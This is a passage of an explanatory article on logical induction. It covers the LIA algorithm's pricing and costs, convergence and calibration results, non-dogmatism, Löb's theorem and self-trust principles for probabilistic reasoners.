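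(1/2)(0.6 − p) + (1/4)(0.9 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p,

which is zero when p = 0.7. The adjustment rule would also find this price. From 50 cents, where the firm wants 0.15 shares, it moves to 65 cents, then to 68.75, and gets closer to 70 with each step.

At 70 cents, after weighting, the doubter sells 0.05 shares and the optimist buys 0.05, so the optimist pays the doubter 3.5 cents through the reasoner. If someone proves A, the doubter owes 5 cents on the shares he sold and the optimist collects 5 cents, which leaves the optimist 1.5 cents ahead and the doubter 1.5 cents behind. If someone refutes A, the shares are worthless and the doubter keeps the 3.5 cents. The reasoner breaks even in both cases. In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the general idea as choosing prices so that the traders mostly trade with each other.

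MarketMaker can set a price other than 70 cents, as long as the firm can't gain more than a set limit. On day 2 the limit is 25 cents, so even a price of 30 cents would pass, since the firm would buy 0.3 shares and gain at most 21 cents. If these were still the only two traders on day 10, the limit would be about a tenth of a cent, and the price would have to be between roughly 69.6 and 70.2 cents.

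Proofs affect the prices through the budgets. Suppose someone proved A before the two began trading, and both traders place the same orders every day. Before weighting, the doubter sells 0.1 shares a day at 70 cents, losing 3 cents a day. After 34 days he has used up a budget of 1 dollar, so the version of him with that budget stops trading. His total weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the price that balances the orders rises to 75 cents. The price rises to 80 cents when his 2-dollar budget runs out, and to 84 cents when his 3-dollar budget does. These two traders alone would never push it past 90 cents, because the optimist stops buying there. But the full list also includes traders who buy a proved sentence at any price below a dollar.

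The algorithm learns about mathematics only in this way. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, its input consists only of facts such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", with no indication of what the numbered sentences mean. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* objects that logical induction ignores the structure of sentences containing "every" or "some". For example, it doesn't relate "3 has this property" to "some number has this property". The objection holds for prices on early days, when the two sentences are treated as separate units. But once the deductive process proves that the first implies the second, a trader can profit whenever the first costs more than the second.

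### What the algorithm costs

Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful running time for LIA. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions, and elsewhere they describe it as abysmal. Even with only ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101^10 possible price lists, or about 10^20, and MarketMaker may have to check 1,024 assignments of truth values for each one. The allowed gain also halves every day, so whole cents soon become too coarse, and new traders keep bringing in new sentences. Budgeter adds a separate calculation for each open world that the trader's order can distinguish.

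The order of the list of traders causes another delay. If the list goes through programs in order of length, a 100-bit program could come after about 10^30 others. That program would not make its first trade until about day 10^30, and its weight in the firm would then be tiny. Someone who knew which traders were useful could put them near the front, but the proof doesn't require this and the algorithm can't do it itself.

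The reasoner also can't direct the algorithm towards a question she cares about. If she wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture, for example, she can't make it spend its time on sentences that bear on the conjecture.

Some of this computation is unavoidable, since no program can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that inductors which compute each day's prices faster will take more days to settle on good ones, but they leave the size of this trade-off open. There is also no computable rule for how soon a theorem's price will get close to 1.

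Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues never intended logical inductors for practical use. They compare their method with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and which no computer can carry out. The basic idea of Solomonoff's theory, to consult many experts and reward the accurate ones, is now common in statistics and machine learning, and they hope logical induction will be useful in the same way. The experts in logical induction are traders, and they have an easier job than Solomonoff's because they can help correct the prices just by exploiting inconsistencies, without predicting anything.

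### Code and simpler relatives

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a working version of the algorithm, written for simplicity rather than speed. The user supplies a trader with each new observation, and the code looks for prices that this trader can't exploit, rather than going through all possible programs. The published example makes two updates and prices three sentences about the color of the sky and whether the world is round. After the first update, "the sky is blue" has probability 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has probability 0. After the second, the two probabilities are swapped.

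The prices after the first update break the law about implication as badly as possible, since the sky can't be blue without being blue or green. The code may still be correct, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. The prices are probably this bad because the search stops at the first ones within the day's allowance, which is still large at the start. The example shows that the steps can run on a computer, but two updates are far too few to test whether the probabilities become any good.

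The search is much easier with only one price to set. If the trader would still buy at 1 dollar, the price can be 1 dollar, and if he would sell even at 0, it can be 0. Otherwise his order changes from buying to selling somewhere in between, and the reasoner can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval instead of trying every fraction. A similar idea was used in forecasting before logical induction. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* describes a game in which a forecaster announces a forecast, a sceptic bets against it, and the outcome follows. For any continuous betting strategy, the forecaster in a suitable version of the game can keep the sceptic's capital from ever increasing.

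*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys algorithms of this kind, which choose forecasts by correcting past mistakes. Perdomo and Recht consider the approach much simpler than methods based on fixed-point theory. But the forecaster in this game learns each outcome before the next round. A logical inductor must price many sentences together, a trader's order for one sentence can depend on the prices of all the others, and some sentences may never be settled.

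*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) applies markets to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It proposes two general designs and suggests that the traders could adjust their own parameters by the methods used to train neural networks. It doesn't provide a logical inductor that needs less computation. It says the most pressing need is for precise theoretical results, including guarantees like those of logical induction that a market will give the best policy a fair chance. A Python library for building such markets was still only planned.

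### Using a narrower class of traders

The existence proof depends very little on the traders running in polynomial time. It requires a program that can list the traders and run each of them for one day, and the traders' orders must be continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues note that linear-time traders would work just as well. If TradingFirm's list contains those traders instead, the same MarketMaker, Budgeter and proof give a market that no linear-time trader can exploit.

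The guarantee then covers fewer mistakes. In an extreme case, the only trader compares the price of A with the price of "not not A" and buys the cheaper one. The reasoner could price every sentence at 0 forever, including theorems, because the two prices would always match. With linear-time traders, she would have to respect far more patterns, but she could still miss one that takes quadratic time to spot. The theory of randomness also requires choosing a class of strategies, since a sequence of coin tosses counts as random if no betting strategy in the class can win without limit on it. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) points out that two of the main definitions, computable randomness and Martin-Löf randomness, use different classes.

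A narrower class of traders also reduces the minimum computing time. The reasoner only has to outthink the traders she faces, so if they run in linear time, the prices no longer have to take more than polynomial time to compute. LIA itself would still be slow, because the list of linear-time traders is infinite and MarketMaker still tries every list of fractions in turn. A short, fixed list of traders would remove the wait for useful traders to join, but the guarantee would then hold only against those traders.

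Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest restricting the formulas so that the number of shares is a piecewise-linear function of the prices, made of finitely many flat pieces joined without gaps. The doubter's and optimist's orders have this form. On each piece, a fixed point satisfies a set of linear equations, so some exact solution consists of fractions, and the reasoner could solve for it instead of searching for an approximation. With many sentences, there could still be a huge number of pieces to examine. Budgeter would also need to change, because it divides by an amount that depends on the day's prices, so its orders are generally not piecewise linear even when the trader's are.

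## Checking that the probabilities converge and what they learn on the way

The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. To show that such prices are also good beliefs, Garrabrant and colleagues repeatedly suppose that the prices lack some good property, describe an efficient trader who would then exploit them, and conclude that a logical inductor must have the property. The results therefore hold for every logical inductor over a consistent theory, not just LIA.

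Some of the results are about the limits that the prices approach. Getting theorems right in the limit is easy. A program can give every sentence probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Every theorem ends up at 1, but stays at 0 until the program finds its proof. Demski published an algorithm in 2012 whose limits are also coherent for independent sentences. Giving a sentence a good probability long before its proof can be found is harder, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider this the main appeal of logical induction.

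### Why every price settles

Suppose the price of A is 40 cents on infinitely many days and 60 cents on infinitely many others. A trader can repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60. Each cycle earns him 20 cents whether or not A is true, because he no longer holds the share. He is never down more than 40 cents, so he exploits the market. Any price that never settled would keep falling below some number and rising above a higher one, and a trader could exploit it in the same way. A logical inductor can't be exploited like this, so all its prices converge.

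This trader breaks the continuity rule, because he buys a whole share at 40 cents and nothing at 41. Garrabrant and colleagues fix this with a soft threshold, a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 over a narrow band. For a cut-off c and a band of width d, the weight for "x is above c" is

- 0 if x ≤ c,
- (x − c)/d if c < x ≤ c + d,
- 1 if x > c + d.

The weight for "x is below c" is the mirror image. With bands 5 cents wide, a trader who already holds H shares can place the order

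(1 − H) × (weight for "price below 45 cents") − H × (weight for "price above 55 cents").

If the trader has no shares and the price is 42.5 cents, he buys half a share. At 40 cents or less he buys enough to hold one full share, and at 60 cents or more he sells everything.

The factors 1 − H and H keep his holdings between zero and one share. Without them, he might buy and sell 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000. He would profit from each batch, but his possible losses would grow without limit, so his trading would not count as exploiting the market. The limit on his holdings keeps his losses to at most 45 cents. He buys only below 45 cents and sells only above 55, so he earns at least 10 cents on each share he buys and then sells. If the price kept swinging, his cash would grow without limit.

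### Why the limits obey the laws of probability

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that limits like these form a coherent set of probabilities if they meet three conditions. Every theorem must have limit 1, and every refutable sentence must have limit 0. If the theory proves that A and B can't both be true, the limit for "A or B" must be the sum of the limits for A and B.

If the price of a theorem such as "1+1=2" settled below 1 dollar, say at 50 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share every day. If the price of a refutable sentence settled above zero, the trader could do the same by selling a share every day.

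For the third condition, suppose A and B can't both be true, and the prices settle at 40 cents for A, 30 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". Once someone has proved that A and B can't both be true, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of 70 cents and buy a share of "A or B" for 60. If either sentence is true, he owes a dollar on it and collects a dollar on "A or B". If both are false, he owes and collects nothing. He keeps 10 cents either way, and he can repeat the trade every day.

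These traders have to start after the prices have nearly settled, and it is possible that nobody knows when that is. But the proof only requires that such a day exists, because the criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader, including one whose program contains the right starting day as a fixed number.

In the limit, the reasoner is a perfect Bayesian. Her probabilities for independent sentences describe a distribution over all consistent ways of completing the theory.

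### Believing theorems before anyone has proved them

A slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though the theory can't prove this in general. The theory can still prove the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" for each n, because running the program on n gives a proof. But the first proof might take 1 day, the second 10 days and the third 100. At that rate, the tenth would take a billion days.

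These sentences form an efficiently computable sequence, which means that an algorithm can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n, however hard it is to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about such sequences that they call provability induction. If every member is a theorem, the probability the reasoner gives the nth member on day n tends to 1, and if every member is refutable, it tends to 0. So from some day onwards, the reasoner is at least 99 percent sure on day n that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if the proof is billions of days away.

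The trader in the proof buys a share of the nth sentence if it costs less than 90 cents on day n, then waits until that sentence is proved before buying again. The trader never has more than 90 cents at risk and earns at least 10 cents on each purchase. If the nth sentence's price on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any other cut-off below a dollar.

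Pairing the nth sentence with the nth day is arbitrary. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form an efficiently computable sequence too, so the reasoner learns to keep up with two new sentences a day. She also learns to believe sentence number n² by day n.

The reasoner can learn to believe a sequence of theorems promptly, however long their proofs are. In their August 2016 slides, Garrabrant and colleagues take any computable function f and construct sentences G(n) that mean "no proof of G(n) has f(n) or fewer characters". If G(n) had such a short proof, the theory could check that proof and so refute G(n). It would then both prove and refute G(n), which a consistent theory can't do. But the theory can prove G(n) by going through every text of up to f(n) characters. Each G(n) is therefore a theorem with no proof of f(n) or fewer characters, and the reasoner still comes to believe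 it by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results, begins to trust new ones immediately.

The reasoner also learns how sentences are related, such as which claims exclude each other. For the slow program, exactly one of "outputs 0 on input n", "outputs 1 on input n" and "outputs 2 on input n" is true. Once n is large enough, a logical inductor's prices for these three sentences on day n add up to nearly 1 dollar. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each, since exactly one will eventually pay out.

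The reasoner learns more complicated relationships in the same way. Suppose sentences come in groups of seven, and exactly three in each group are true. The reasoner learns to make the seven prices add up to about 3 dollars, even when she can't tell which three are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any linear equation or inequality between truth values that an efficient program can write out.

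### Guessing the digits of pi

Provability induction doesn't tell the reasoner how likely a remote digit of pi is to be a 7, because some claims of this form are theorems and others are refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits so remote that computing them is hopeless. Their nth sentence is the claim that digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any fixed tower of exponents. A sensible reasoner would give each sentence a probability of about 10 percent, unless she could find a pattern in the digits.

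The theorem therefore requires that no efficient rule can find such a pattern. A rule gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, which may vary continuously with the market's prices, and the weights must add up to infinity. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient rule of this kind,

(total weight of the true sentences among the first n) / (total weight of the first n sentences)

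tends to p as n grows. For any such sequence of sentences that the theory can prove or refute, the price of the nth sentence on day n also tends to p.

To see why, suppose the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10 percent but the price is 8 cents on infinitely many days. A trader who buys on those days gains 2 cents a share on average, because choosing days by their prices is a permitted rule and so sevens can't be rarer on the days he chooses. He must also limit how many unsettled shares he holds, because until someone computes the digits, all of those shares are worthless in some open worlds.

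Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, so the 10 percent figure depends on an assumption. The figure is also temporary, because each price eventually goes to 0 or 1.

The opposite question is whether the reasoner is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 percent of the sentences she calls 80 percent likely turn out to be true. Suppose an efficiently computable sequence contains only sentences that the theory can prove or refute. The nth sentence counts only if its price on day n is between 79 and 81 cents, and it gets partial weight if the price is near either end of that range. If the total weight is infinite and the weighted fraction of true sentences converges, it converges to a value between 79 and 81 percent. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it.

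A reasoner's calibration may never settle, even when the reasoner does as well as anyone could. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group has its own remote digit of pi, and all the sentences in the group are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. The right probability for each sentence is 50 percent. From the second group on, each group is more than nine times as large as all the earlier groups together, so over 90 percent of the sentences so far are true at the end of a true group, and under 10 percent are true at the end of a false one. A reasoner who always said 50 percent would look badly calibrated most of the time. A stronger version of the pseudorandomness theorem covers this case by considering only rules that spread their weight out enough for earlier answers to arrive. It implies that a logical inductor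 learns to say 50 percent here, assuming the digits are unpredictable.

Good calibration alone doesn't prove much. A reasoner whose 80 percent forecasts come true too rarely can improve her calibration by also saying 80 percent about things she is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about bias, the average difference between a sentence's probability and its truth value. If an efficient rule selects some of the sentences and the bias on them converges, it converges to zero. If an efficient program can also determine each selected sentence's truth value before the next one comes up, the bias always converges to zero.

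### Keeping an open mind about independent sentences

No proof settles an independent sentence, so the reasoner might become certain that it is true or false without ever learning of her mistake. To show that this doesn't happen, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who buys shares of such a sentence A. He buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25, another below 12.5, and so on, so he spends less than 1 dollar in total. If the price tended to 0, he would keep buying shares without limit. Because the theory never refutes A, there is always an open world in which A is true and each of his shares is worth a dollar. He would therefore exploit the market, so the price can't tend to 0.

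The same argument, with selling in place of buying, shows that the price of a sentence that is never proved can't tend to 1. This property is called non-dogmatism. It applies only to the limit, so a logical inductor can give such a sentence a price of 1 on a particular day, as long as it lowers the price later.

The limit for A also depends on how simple A is. If the shortest program that writes out A is k bits long, and the theory doesn't refute A, the limit is at least C × 2^(−k), where C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences.

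A theory can also have infinitely many axioms, as ZFC, the standard theory of sets, does. If the reasoner gave each axiom an independent probability of 50 percent, the probability that they were all true would be zero. But if she is a logical inductor and the axioms are consistent with what she already accepts, her limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true never falls below some fixed positive number, however large n is.

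This openness lets her accept new axioms. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of A given B is

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

A logical inductor's early prices can imply a conditional probability above 100 percent. If "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, dividing the first price by the second gives A a probability of 1,200 percent given B, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 100 percent. They prove that the conditional prices still form a logical inductor over the theory with B added as an axiom.

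The main idea is a bet that is cancelled if B is false. A trader buys a share of "A and B" and sells P(A given B) shares of B. The two trades cost nothing overall unless the 100 percent limit applies. If B is false, all the shares are worthless, so nobody owes anything. If B is true, the trader gets the same result as buying a share of A at the conditional price. Anyone who could exploit the conditional prices could therefore use such bets to exploit the original market. These bets require dividing by the price of B, and non-dogmatism keeps this price away from 0 in the long run if the theory doesn't refute B.

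The reasoner can even add infinitely many axioms by conditioning on the first n of them on day n. For example, she could start with no axioms of arithmetic and become a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic this way.

### Trusting arithmetic without being certain that it is consistent

Provability induction and non-dogmatism together show how far a logical inductor trusts the theory it learns from. Assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and let f be any computable function, even one as fast-growing as Ack(n, n). For each n, Peano arithmetic can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, by checking every possible proof up to that length. The sentence stating this is short even if f(n) is enormous, because it can contain the program for f instead of the number itself. These sentences therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the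 probability that the reasoner assigns on day n to there being no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows.

The sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" covers proofs of every length and is independent of Peano arithmetic. By non-dogmatism, its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1, but no theorem guarantees that it is high. The deductive process never rules out the open worlds in which a "non-standard" number, larger than every ordinary number, encodes a supposed proof of a contradiction.

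A program could also pass the test for proofs of limited length by assuming every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. A logical inductor can reject inconsistent theories sooner. If an efficient program lists such theories, the inductor learns to reject the nth one by day n, even if that theory's shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to check. The inductor can also come to trust theories stronger than its own. For example, if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to expect no proof of a contradiction in ZFC within f(n) symbols.

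She treats programs that never halt in much the same way. If the theory can't prove that a particular program runs forever, she never becomes certain that it does. But for any computable function f, she expects by day n that it will run for more than f(n) steps.

### Why no such reasoner can be certain of every true generalisation

Gaifman suggested that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a generalisation should become certain of it. A logical inductor fails this test because it does not become certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is a generalisation over all possible proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues report that any reasoner whose probabilities are computable and have coherent limits must fail it too.

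We can show this with another liar sentence. Suppose a program computes the reasoner's prices, their limits are coherent over Peano arithmetic, and the price of every true generalisation about computable facts converges to 1. Call a day steady for a sentence if the sentence's price on every later day is within 25 cents of its price on that day. Every sentence has a steady day, because its price converges. The claim that a particular day is steady for a sentence is a generalisation about all later days, and a program can check each instance.

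Let S be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on its first steady day is below 50 cents. Suppose that day is day 100 and the price is 45 cents. "Day 100 is steady" is a true generalisation, so its limit is 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the price of S on day 100 is 45 cents and that no earlier day is steady, since each earlier day's price is followed by one too far from it. Together these facts imply S, so the limit for S must be 1. But because day 100 is steady, the price of S never rises above 70 cents after that day, so its limit cannot be 1.

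If the price on day 100 is 50 cents or more, the same facts imply that S is false, so its price must converge to 0. But the price never falls below 25 cents again. Either way we get a contradiction, so no such reasoner exists.

This argument requires fully coherent limits. Sawin and Demski proved a stronger result in 2013, which Garrabrant and colleagues summarise. No program can approximate beliefs that are both non-dogmatic and certain of every true generalisation, even if those beliefs are coherent only in a very weak sense. A logical inductor is computable, coherent in the limit and non-dogmatic, so it can't be certain of every true generalisation.

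A theory of logical uncertainty therefore has to give up either certainty about true generalisations or probabilities that a program can approximate. The probabilities that Hutter and colleagues described in 2013 keep the certainty, while a logical inductor gives it up. The advantage of giving it up is that a logical inductor can take any sentence consistent with its theory as a new axiom, even "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", and remain a logical inductor.

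### Why no program can say how long to wait

The price of every theorem tends to 1, so it is natural to ask how long this takes. Suppose a program could answer the question. Given a theorem A and a margin ε, it would compute a day f(A, ε) after which the price of A always stays above 1 − ε. Garrabrant and colleagues show that we could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem, by running two searches at the same time:

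- The first search looks for a proof of A.
- The second search looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(A, 1/b) on which the price of A is 1 − 1/b or less.

If A is a theorem, the first search finds a proof, and the second never finds anything, because we assumed f is correct. If A is not a theorem, the first search never ends, but by non-dogmatism the price of A has a limit below 1. So for some b, the price is below 1 − 1/b on every late enough day, and the second search succeeds. One of the two searches always ends, so we can always find out whether A is a theorem. No program can do this for every sentence, so f can't be computable.

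Logical induction shares this weakness with any method whose computable prices tend to 1 for theorems and don't tend to 1 for other sentences, because the same proof works for all of them. The proof applies even to the simple program that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof.

### Whether long-run guarantees are worth having

The most serious objection to all these results is that they guarantee nothing about any particular day. By provability induction, the probability of the nth sentence on day n eventually stays above 0.99, but that may take a trillion days, since the criterion allows bad probabilities on any finite number of days. For a single question, such as the twin prime conjecture, the theorems guarantee only that the probability will converge, and that its limit will be 1 if the conjecture can be proved and 0 if it can be refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues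 accept much of this, and say there is plenty of room to disagree about how well logical induction achieves a property that holds only in the long run.

Their comparison with Solomonoff's theory of prediction suggests a reply. Solomonoff's method precisely defines good prediction, even though no program can carry it out. It predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a limited total error, with no guarantee about when those errors will occur.

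For an endless sequence of yes-or-no facts that the theory doesn't constrain, the limits of a logical inductor give every finite string of answers at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. The reverse doesn't hold, because Solomonoff's method gives zero probability to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, while a logical inductor's limits give this set positive probability.

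LIA's errors are limited too, because it limits each trader's winnings. The trader behind provability induction needs a budget of only 1 dollar and gains at least 10 cents each time he buys. If he were in twentieth place, where his winnings are limited to about 6.3 million dollars, he could buy theorems for less than 90 cents at most about 63 million times. But he waits for each proof before he buys again. The next proof may take a billion days, during which LIA could underprice any number of other theorems without his profiting.

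The comparison is a good reason to use logical induction as an account of what good reasoning is, as people use Solomonoff's theory. It doesn't justify relying on the probability that a logical inductor assigns to a particular sentence on a particular day.

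## Strict self-trust and why it fails for a reasoner that can describe itself

A logical inductor's probabilities can be poor on any particular day, so the reasoner has good reason to care what she will think after more work. The simplest policy is to accept now whatever she will conclude later. Logicians have studied this policy for proofs and philosophers for probabilities, and in both cases it fails for a reasoner who can form sentences about her own conclusions.

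### Why a theory can't prove that its own proofs are reliable

Let T be Peano arithmetic, or any theory that extends it with a computable list of axioms. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of A in T", and let the arrow stand for "if … then". A theory that fully trusted its own proofs would prove

□A → A

for every sentence A. In words, if T proves A, then A is true. People who accept the axioms of arithmetic usually accept all of these statements too. The statements would also save work, because someone who knew only that a proof of A exists could conclude A without seeing the proof.

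Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. For example, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture itself, which makes the first statement redundant.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence, which the diagonal lemma supplies. The lemma is the general form of the construction from F. For any formula with one blank, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the result of filling the blank with that sentence's own code number. The proof also needs three standard facts about □, which Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, list among their preliminaries:

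- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can check the proof.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A, because the argument that T can check its proofs is itself one that T can carry out.

Suppose T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → A, so S means "if T proves this sentence, then A".

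1. T proves S → (□S → A), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. T therefore proves □S → □(□S → A), because joining a proof of S to the proof from step 1 gives a proof of □S → A.
3. T also proves □S → □□S, as it does for every sentence. Joining a proof of □S to a proof of □S → A gives a proof of A, so T proves □S → □A.
4. We assumed that T proves □A → A, so T proves □S → A.
5. S is equivalent to □S → A, so T proves S.
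6. T can check this proof, so T proves □S.
7. From □S → A and □S, T proves A.

A theory that proved □A → A for every A would therefore prove every sentence, including "1+1=3". Only an inconsistent theory can prove all these statements of self-trust, and a proof in an inconsistent theory gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is a contradiction such as "0=1". T refutes "0=1", so the statement "if T proves 0=1, then 0=1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0=1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, then T proves "0=1". So if T is consistent, it can't prove even its own consistency.

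This doesn't make T's proofs unreliable. Someone outside T can add every statement □A → A as an axiom, and these axioms are true if T's theorems are. The resulting theory is stronger and proves that whatever T proves holds, statement by statement, but Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about its own proofs in the same way.

A limited reasoner only looks at proofs up to some length, and for any fixed k, T does prove "if A has a proof of at most k characters, then A". T does so by checking every text up to that length, which can take far longer than reading the proof would have, so it saves no work. A single argument covering every length would be more useful, but a bounded version of Löb's theorem limits such arguments. Take a sentence A(k) for each number k. Roughly, if T proves in a single argument that, for all large k, A(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k characters, then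 T proves A(k) for all large k. A theory with such an argument for every family of sentences would again prove false sentences.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a surprising consequence of the bounded theorem. A program reads another program's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that the other will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and his colleagues showed in 2022 that for large k, two copies of this program find the proof and cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. The bounded theorem applies because the program's code guarantees that a short enough proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation.

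### Van Fraassen's principle for probabilities

A reasoner who assigns probabilities can trust her later conclusions without treating them as infallible. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's trust in itself is separate from its trust in the theory it learns from.

Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this kind in 1984 and called it Reflection. Maher (1992) also credits Michael Goldstein, who published a similar claim a year earlier. If P₀ is a person's present probability and P₁ her probability at some later time, the rule is

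P₀(A given P₁(A) = p) = p.

We can call this strict self-trust, because if she learns that her later probability will be p, she must adopt exactly p now. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* states the rule only for values of p to which she gives a probability above zero.

Strict self-trust implies a simpler rule, that her present probability must equal the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

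P₀(A) = the sum, over all p, of p × P₀(P₁(A) = p).

Suppose someone checking a long proof thinks she is equally likely to be 90 percent or 30 percent confident in it by tomorrow. Her confidence today should be 60 percent, the average of the two, because if she expected it to rise or fall on average, she should already have changed it.

The rule about averages doesn't imply strict self-trust. Suppose she thinks the proof is 70 percent likely to be correct if she ends up at 90 percent, and 50 percent likely if she ends up at 30. The 70 and 50 average to 60, just as the 90 and 30 do, so she obeys the rule. But she expects to overreact to whatever she finds tomorrow, so she would not adopt tomorrow's number if she learned it today.

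### Why someone who learns only from evidence has strict self-trust

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer. By the laws of probability, she must believe it today. If she doesn't yet know what the evidence will show, her present belief is a mixture of the beliefs she might hold tomorrow.

The same reasoning gives strict self-trust. Suppose a laboratory will report tomorrow that it found Scarlet's fingerprints, her hair or nothing. A detective would be 80 percent sure of Scarlet's guilt after either of the first two reports and 20 percent sure after the third. If the detective learns today only that she will be 80 percent sure tomorrow, she can infer that the laboratory will find fingerprints or hair. She can't tell which, but Scarlet is 80 percent likely to be guilty in either case, so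 the detective should be 80 percent sure today.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proves this in general for a reasoner who is certain that she will revise her probability for A by Bayes' theorem and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that the reasoner knows her own present probabilities and that exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will arrive. Under these assumptions, strict self-trust follows from the ordinary laws of probability, without any argument about betting.

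### The betting argument

Van Fraassen's original defence of the principle was a Dutch book with bets at two different times. Take the reasoner who expects to overreact. She is equally likely to be at 90 or 30 percent tomorrow, and she thinks the proof is 70 percent likely to be correct if she ends up at 90. A bookie offers her the following deals, each of which is fair by her own probabilities at the time:

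- Today he buys a share of "the proof is correct" from her for 70 cents. They cancel this deal if her probability tomorrow is not 90 percent.
- Today he also sells her a fifth of a share of "my probability tomorrow will be 90 percent" for 10 cents.
- Tomorrow, if her probability is 90 percent, he sells her a share of "the proof is correct" for 90 cents.

If she ends up at 90 percent, he has bought a share for 70 cents and sold one for 90, so he is 20 cents ahead whether or not the proof is correct. He owes her 20 cents on the fifth of a share, for which she paid him 10, so his total gain is 10 cents. If she ends up at 30 percent, they cancel the first deal, the fifth of a share is worthless, and he keeps the 10 cents she paid for it.

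In general, let d be her present probability that her later probability for A will be p, and let q be her present probability for A given that it will be. If p is larger than q, the bookie can guarantee himself a gain of d × (p − q). If q is larger, he takes the other side of every bet and gains d × (q − p). So a bookie can guarantee a profit from anyone who violates strict self-trust for a value of p that she considers possible but not certain.

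### A sentence for which no later probability can be right

The construction from F gives a liar sentence about the future. Let L be a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's probability for L on some later day is below 0.5. Any news about her later probability tells her whether L is true:

| Her later probability for L | L is | Her present probability for L, given that value | What strict self-trust requires |
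|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | true | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | false | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | false | 0 | 0.7 |

No other value of p works either. If p is below 0.5, L is true, so she should be certain of L, but strict self-trust requires a probability below 0.5. If p is 0.5 or more, L is false, so she should give it probability 0, but strict self-trust requires at least 0.5. In both cases, the two probabilities differ by at least one half.

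Suppose the reasoner learns from a perfectly reliable fortune-teller that she will give L a probability of 30 percent next week. She can infer that L is true, so she would be foolish to adopt the 30 percent herself. Her estimate today can be better than next week's because she has been told a fact about next week that settles whether L is true.

Replacing the exact value with a range doesn't help. A looser rule might require only that her present probability for a sentence be at least 0.5, given that her later probability for it is at least 0.5. But L is false whenever its later probability is at least 0.5, so her present probability for L given that condition should be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor handles this as a good reasoner should. For each day n, they take a liar sentence L about its own probability on some later day f(n). The claim "L is true and its later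 probability is at least 0.5" contradicts itself, and the probability that the inductor gives this claim on day n tends to 0 as n grows. They therefore regard the looser rule as undesirable as well as false, and their own condition replaces the sharp cut-off with a soft threshold.

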